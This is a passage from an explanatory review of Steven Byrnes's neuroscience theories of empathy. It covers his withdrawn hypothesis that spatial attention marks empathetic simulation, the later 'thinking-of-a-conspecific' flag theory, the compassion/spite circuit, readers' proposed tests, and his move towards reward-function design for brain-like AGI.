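In other cases the location itself doesn't help. If you are holding a crying baby against your chest, version 1 can work only if the brainstem locates attention precisely enough to tell the baby's face from your own shoulder. It would be strange if empathy became less reliable as people got closer, particularly between a parent and a baby. On the phone, a friend's voice comes from beside your ear or, with earphones, seems to come from inside your head. If your attention goes to the sound, then under version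 1 your brainstem treats your friend's distress as your own. You might instead picture your friend somewhere else, as with the absent Zoe, but then the hypothesis requires people on the phone to do this every time they react to the other person's feelings. Version 2 can use the voice to raise the flag, but it still needs a location away from your body.

A memory in which you see yourself from outside has the opposite problem. For example, you might remember a bad speech by picturing yourself at the front of the room. The embarrassment is yours, but your attention is on a figure some distance away. Version 1 implies that you are simulating someone else. Version 2 may imply the same, because a figure that looks human could raise the flag when you think about it from your present viewpoint. This may be partly right, since people can pity or scold their past selves much as they would another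 person.

Experiments can also separate people's sense of self from their bodies. *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which participants watched their own bodies through a camera placed behind them. When either the participant or the camera moved, the felt locations of the body and the viewpoint could differ. People can also identify with a figure on a screen. In *The (Gami)fictional Ego-Center*, Friehs, Schäfer and Frings (2022) taught participants to associate one avatar with themselves. Participants then recognised correct pairings with their own avatar faster than pairings with other avatars, and this advantage was larger when the label appeared at the avatar's torso than at its legs. These studies don't measure empathy, but they suggest that people don't always experience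 what is outside their bodies as separate from themselves.

### Tests that readers proposed

One reader compared the problem to vision, which researchers have learned a lot about from illusions, and asked how actors make us feel for people who don't exist and what rules film directors follow so that cuts between camera angles don't confuse us. Films could test version 2 in particular. If a director cuts from a hero's face to a villain's face in the same part of the screen, a circuit that matches thoughts by location might combine the villain's glee with the viewer's affection for the hero. If viewers never make this mistake, even for a moment, the brain probably has a better way of keeping track of people.

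The reader who asked Byrnes about neglect also suggested Balint's syndrome, in which people have trouble seeing more than one object at a time and trouble reaching for what they see. Byrnes set both aside because they are cortical disorders, and noted that brainstem damage is rarer and often lethal. He couldn't think of any specifically social consequences that would shed light on his idea.

He may have dismissed these disorders too quickly. In his account, the cortex signals to the brainstem where to put attention during a simulation, so damage to the cortex could disrupt that signal even if the brainstem is healthy. Patients with left-sided neglect might react less to the feelings of someone they know is sitting on their left. A weaker reaction would be informative only if they had noticed the person and understood what that person was feeling, since failing to do either would be a simpler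 explanation.

Byrnes was more interested in the temporoparietal junction, a region of the cortex towards the back and side of the brain. It seems to include areas involved in spatial attention, and it plays some part in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Reading about this overlap helped prompt him to write the post, though he said he still didn't fully understand the region and ought to read the studies of patients with damage there. Hartelius and colleagues note that researchers have linked the same region to out-of-body experiences. The overlap fits Byrnes's hypothesis and Graziano and Kastner's theory equally well, and it doesn't show that the brainstem uses the location of attention to interpret feelings.

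A reader proposed the further prediction that people who pay less spatial attention to others should have weaker social emotions, because the circuit would fire less often. The reader thought this was probably true, based on a ChatGPT answer they had not looked into. Even a well-run study would not do much to test Byrnes's hypothesis, because nearly every theory of empathy predicts that people who pay little attention to others will react less to their feelings, if only because they notice fewer of them.

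A better experiment would keep the other person's feelings equally noticeable and change only where the listener's attention goes. For example, people could hear a distressed friend either through earphones, with the voice seeming to come from inside the head, or through a loudspeaker across the room. If they reacted just as strongly and appropriately with their attention inside their own heads, that would be strong evidence against version 1. The experimenters would need to check where attention was at the right moment, perhaps by testing whether people noticed faint taps on the body sooner than faint lights across the room. Otherwise Byrnes could explain away a negative result, much as he does with picking up a cup, by supposing that attention had briefly gone to the imagined friend.

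A recording would count as evidence against version 2 if it showed the is-a-person flag staying as high when someone simulated another person's feelings as when they thought about that person from their own point of view. To make one, researchers would first have to find the neurons that carry the flag.

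## What replaced the hypothesis

Byrnes withdrew the hypothesis in September 2024, in a note he added to the top of *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* He wrote that he had another theory he liked "much better", which he published in November as *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. In a footnote to that post, he mentions that he copied parts of its introduction from an "earlier (wrong) post".

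He did not explain what was wrong with the hypothesis, either in these posts or in the comments under the April one. His end-of-year review, *My AGI safety research* (2024), lists the April post and recalls that many of the leads he followed that year were mostly dead ends, but it doesn't discuss this one. The wording of the September note suggests, but does not state, that he dropped the idea because he had found a better one rather than because an observation refuted it. He may also have noticed the trouble with version 2, which needs the is-a-person flag to go off while you simulate a person.

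The new theory also addresses a problem that the April post did not. Even if the brainstem can recognise a simulation of Zoe's anger, ordinary learning should have removed the signal it recognises, so the theory has to explain why that signal persists.

### Why learning would erase the signal

Beren Millidge argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that brains like ours produce empathy by default. Byrnes objected the same year that the brain would unlearn this response. When you watch someone eat chocolate, the thought of them eating it overlaps with the thought of eating it yourself, so your brain predicts a reward. No chocolate arrives, the learning algorithm corrects the error, and after enough corrections your brain no longer predicts a reward when you see other people eat chocolate.

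Millidge starts from a similar picture of the brain, in which the cortex learns a rich world-model while the innate rewards are few and simple. Nobody can experience every possible situation, so the brain learns a reward model to estimate how good a situation would be from how the cortex represents it. If the cortex represents "she is in pain" much as it represents "I am in pain", the reward model will tend to treat both as bad. Someone with purely selfish innate rewards could then end up caring about others. Millidge adds that a brain could avoid this overlap only by learning every such concept twice, once for oneself and once for everyone else, which would be wasteful.

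Byrnes predicts that people will empathise more with those who resemble them, and cites studies in which they do, both within and across species. He also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when doing so gives another rat a painful shock. These findings fit his theory, but they would also fit a specially evolved mechanism.

Byrnes answered at length in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), using tofu and feta as an example. They look alike, both are food, and you can pick up either with a fork. But liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta. A child who loves tofu might expect to love feta, but will learn from the first bite whether they do. Byrnes argues that "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" work the same way. The cortex has to distinguish them to make good predictions, and only the first leads to a taste and a full stomach. The reward model should therefore learn to value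 only the first.

Byrnes concedes to Millidge that a baby who likes hugs may briefly feel good about seeing someone else hugged. He also concedes that the overlap between the concepts is permanent, since thinking about Ahmed's happiness will always involve some of the neurons that are active when you are happy yourself. But the motivation disappears unless some evolved mechanism prevents the correction.

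Millidge had already accepted part of this in the 2023 exchange. He thought that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and exposure. He suggested that where empathy persists, the brain may intercept the signal and supply a real reward or punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes later proposed something similar. Both think empathy builds on overlapping concepts, and they differ mainly over how much evolution had to add.

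In another defence of learned empathy, a reader argued that people respond well to niceness in almost every setting, so learning would strengthen the habit. Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits once their situation changes, and that teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' well-being even while depending on them. This is a good reply for cases where kindness has stopped being useful, but a weaker one for ordinary kindness that remains useful.

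Byrnes's answer about cringing also limits his argument. He thinks fifty needless cringes are worth it for one that protects you from a real punch, so the brain probably learns only weakly from false alarms. If so, some empathetic signals could last a long time without special protection. He expects the judgment of whether a thought is good or bad to be much more discriminating, because he guesses the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to it.

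### The new mechanism

The November theory protects the signal by controlling when a thought assessor learns. Suppose Zoe comes into view:

1. Innate detectors respond to her and turn on the thinking-of-a-conspecific flag, the successor to the is-a-person flag. (A conspecific is a member of one's own species.) As before, a thought assessor can also turn it on when you merely think of her.
2. An orienting reflex pulls your attention to Zoe and interrupts whatever you were daydreaming about.
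3. The flag briefly withdraws your attention from interoception, the sensing of your own bodily state. You don't choose this.
4. The models of feelings in your cortex no longer have to match what your body is doing. They settle on whatever best fits the rest of your current thought, which is about Zoe.
5. A thought assessor that has learned only from your own feelings converts the result into a signal for the Steering Subsystem. Its learning is switched off while your attention is away from your body, so it never learns that Zoe's feelings fail to predict yours.

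The fourth step relies on an analogy with imagination. You can picture Taylor Swift's new dress while looking at a swamp, because parts of your visual cortex can disconnect from what your eyes are seeing. Byrnes thinks the models of feelings can disconnect from the body in the same way. You know from your own life that smiling goes with pleasure, so when those models are disconnected, seeing Zoe smile can activate your concept of pleasure.

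He warns that such gaps in attention last a fraction of a second and are hard to notice, even in hindsight. If he is right, we can't learn much from introspection about whether the third step happens.

In Byrnes's worked example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss whose conversations with you are often stressful. He supposes that you have two thought assessors for physiological arousal. One takes visual concepts as input and learns only while you are attending to what you see. It learns to associate Zoe's approach with stress, so it raises your arousal when she heads for your desk.

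The other assessor takes concepts of feelings as its input and learns only while you are attending to your own body. It can learn only that when the cortex represents arousal, the body is usually aroused. This is useful to learn, obvious as it seems, because the cortex's concepts have no labels, and the assessor turns one of them into a signal that an innate circuit can use. This assessor responds when Zoe looks stressed. When she is calm and you are terrified, it should not fire, while the visual one should. The Steering Subsystem can then receive signals for both how the situation feels to you and how Zoe seems to feel.

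In the example, you have also been stressed around Zoe many times, so your cortex has presumably learned to associate her with stress, whatever mood she is in. When your attention leaves your body, the thought of her could call up your own stress as easily as her calm. Byrnes's explanation requires the cortex to call up the feelings you attribute to Zoe and not the others you associate with her, and it isn't clear what would make it do so.

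A similar question arises when you imagine losing your temper with Zoe tomorrow. The thought includes both Zoe and anger, but the anger is yours, and with the flag on, the circuit should treat it as hers. Imagined future anger was one of the cases that made detection hard, and the new theory clearly handles it only when the anger has nothing to do with another person.

| | Version 2 (April 2024) | New theory (November 2024) |
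|---|---|---|
| Signal used | The location of attention, together with the flag | A feeling signal that arrives while the flag is on |
| Role of the flag | On when you think about Zoe from your own viewpoint, off when you simulate her | On when you think about Zoe, which withdraws attention from your own body |
| Protection against unlearning | None described | The assessor learns only while you attend to your own body |
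| Scope | Examples about feelings, with no stated limit | Feelings only |

In the new theory, a simulation is marked by the flag's presence rather than its absence, as it was in version 2. This is closer to the footnote in the 2022 chapter, and it removes the awkward requirement that the flag turn off while you are thinking about a person. It also makes several of the hard cases for spatial attention easier to explain. Glaring at a broken laptop shouldn't raise the flag, and it no longer matters whether a crying baby is on your shoulder or across the room.

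### Only feelings

Byrnes thinks even "transient empathetic simulation" may overstate what happens. Perhaps the concept of Zoe brings up the concept of stress, without your taking her perspective or feeling anything on her behalf.

The mechanism also covers only what people feel, which for Byrnes includes pain and temperature. If you wonder whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing, you may well simulate her view, but the flag has no particular connection with that. An innate circuit also couldn't use what you work out about her view, such as that she is looking at a saxophone, because the brainstem has built-in signals for arousal and goosebumps but not for saxophones.

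It follows that social instincts can respond directly only to other people's apparent feelings. Byrnes says this seems right to him. A possible counterexample is that it hurts when someone wrongly believes you are a thief, even if they are calm about it. He could reply that you are reacting to the contempt you imagine behind the belief. That may be correct, but he could reply in a similar way to almost any example.

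A reader proposed a simpler alternative: innate detectors read emotions directly from facial expressions, including ones too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes objected that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also thought that if such brief expressions triggered innate reactions many times a day, we would have learned to notice them, as we do with sudden noises and foul smells. His first objection shows that social intuitions can't depend only on seeing faces, but innate detectors might also respond to tone of voice.

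### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

Byrnes proposes that a compassion/spite circuit determines how the Steering Subsystem reacts when it detects that another person seems pleased or displeased. The circuit has a second innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. On the friend side, the other person's pleasure feels good to you and their displeasure feels bad. On the enemy side, these reactions are reversed, which produces spite and schadenfreude.

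A brief burst of your own arousal scales the reaction according to how much seems to be at stake. You may feel equally friendly towards your neighbour and your boss, but your boss's displeasure hits harder. As a rough formula:

reward = stakes × friendliness × the other person's pleasure

The friendliness value is negative for an enemy, and the pleasure value is negative for someone who is suffering. Byrnes doesn't think arousal always acts as a simple multiplier, because enough of it can be unpleasant by itself.

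Byrnes leaves mostly open how the brain classes someone as a friend or an enemy, though he suggests that people who bring you good things gradually come to be classed as friends. As evidence from animals, he cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, because rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence for or against rats going out of their way to harm rats they hate.

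To his surprise, Byrnes found that the same circuit could explain the drive to feel liked or admired. When Zoe catches your eye or says "hey", your flag comes on, and she is probably thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when her feelings are likely to be about you. Over time, you come to want her to feel good about you, not just to feel good.

This changed his view of whose admiration people want. He used to think it depended on how much they admire the other person, and now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. The theory also predicts that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong cues like eye contact set off their circuit. Byrnes had not checked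 this prediction, and expected other factors to blur the pattern.

### Where the flag might be

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his theory. He calls the two-subsystem model, the innate detectors, and the thought assessors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about his account of how attention and learning are controlled and how other people's feelings are read out. He describes his accounts of the particular instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. "Rock-solid" seems too strong, at least for the brainstem's face detector, because the superior colliculus's response to faces depends so completely on the visual cortex in adult monkeys.

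Byrnes says he doesn't know where most of the parts are. His best guess for the flag is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which are often involved in social behaviour. The friend and enemy neurons are probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus too. He places the visual assessor for arousal in the amygdala and the one for feelings somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. The signal that withdraws attention might involve acetylcholine, serotonin or several systems together.

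He suggests looking for the flag by first locating one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and tracing its outputs. Each target would be a candidate that researchers could study in turn. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would speed this up, and he thinks one could be available within years. Confirming the theory would require finding a cell group that responds to other members of the species and showing that its activity reduces attention to the body and stops the right assessor from learning.

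### Later work

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you. Sympathy Reward makes you want friends to be happy, and Approval Reward makes you want them to think well of you. Schadenfreude Reward makes you want enemies to suffer, and Provocation Reward makes you want to pick fights with them.

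Byrnes also uses the flag to explain dehumanisation. Someone who attends to a person's deformities instead of their face, or sees them as a kind of automaton, may never raise the flag, and so may feel no sympathy. Sympathy itself gives people a motive to do this, since it makes others' suffering unpleasant to think about. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering friends, and suggests they do so partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

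A reader objected that people can admire a rival or pity a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that the friend/enemy setting can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of the person you have in mind. The reader found the explanations plausible but couldn't tell whether they came from one consistent model, since Byrnes seemed to be adding parts as he went. The reader proposed recording people's facial muscle activity while prompting them to alternately admire and condemn the same person, to see whether the two reactions ever overlap.

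Byrnes said that much of his reply had been low-confidence brainstorming. He also said he doubted the value of almost any psychology-style experiment, because he could easily explain either result. For instance, two expressions that seemed to overlap might have come in quick succession. If the theory can be made to fit any result of this kind, the everyday experiences that seem to support it are also weak evidence, so most of the support would have to come from recordings of the cells.

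*Social drives 2* (2025) covers Approval Reward, which Byrnes thinks drives both norm enforcement and status-seeking. One reader argued that Approval Reward could keep people enforcing a norm but not get them to start, at least for harmless offences such as bad fashion. Byrnes called this good pushback and suggested that such social patterns might first arise from non-social causes.

By then he had mostly left neuroscience. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he recalls that after the November 2024 post he sensed diminishing returns from neuroscience and turned to what reward function a brain-like AGI should have. His largest worry about copying human social instincts is that they may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, within a human society where no one has overwhelming power. In the January 2026 revision of his introductory series, announced in *New version of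 “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he makes reward-function design a research priority. Later that year he spent four months working on how AGI might use something like human social drives. He published the results as *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, warning that the ideas badly needed scrutiny.

Most outside comment has been about the programme as a whole. One reviewer of the 2024 summary doubted that the programme would ever yield an explicit description of human values that someone could program into an AI. The reviewer still thought it useful for connecting brain science with mathematical theories of agents, and wanted the two connected more directly.

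In spring 2026 Byrnes returned to the theory itself. He renamed the thinking-of-a-conspecific flag the "social attention reflex", because he now thought of it as a fast reaction like a startle. In May he rewrote the central sections to remove errors and confusion, and dropped the example of the stressed boss. The new text has an explicit gate that lets the feeling signal through only while the reflex is active. It also explains more clearly why learning is switched off. The hero of a novel may be in a rage while you feel mildly angry or not angry at all, so an assessor that learned as you read would get worse at recognising anger. The third version of the preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, dated 27 May 2026, followed about a week later.
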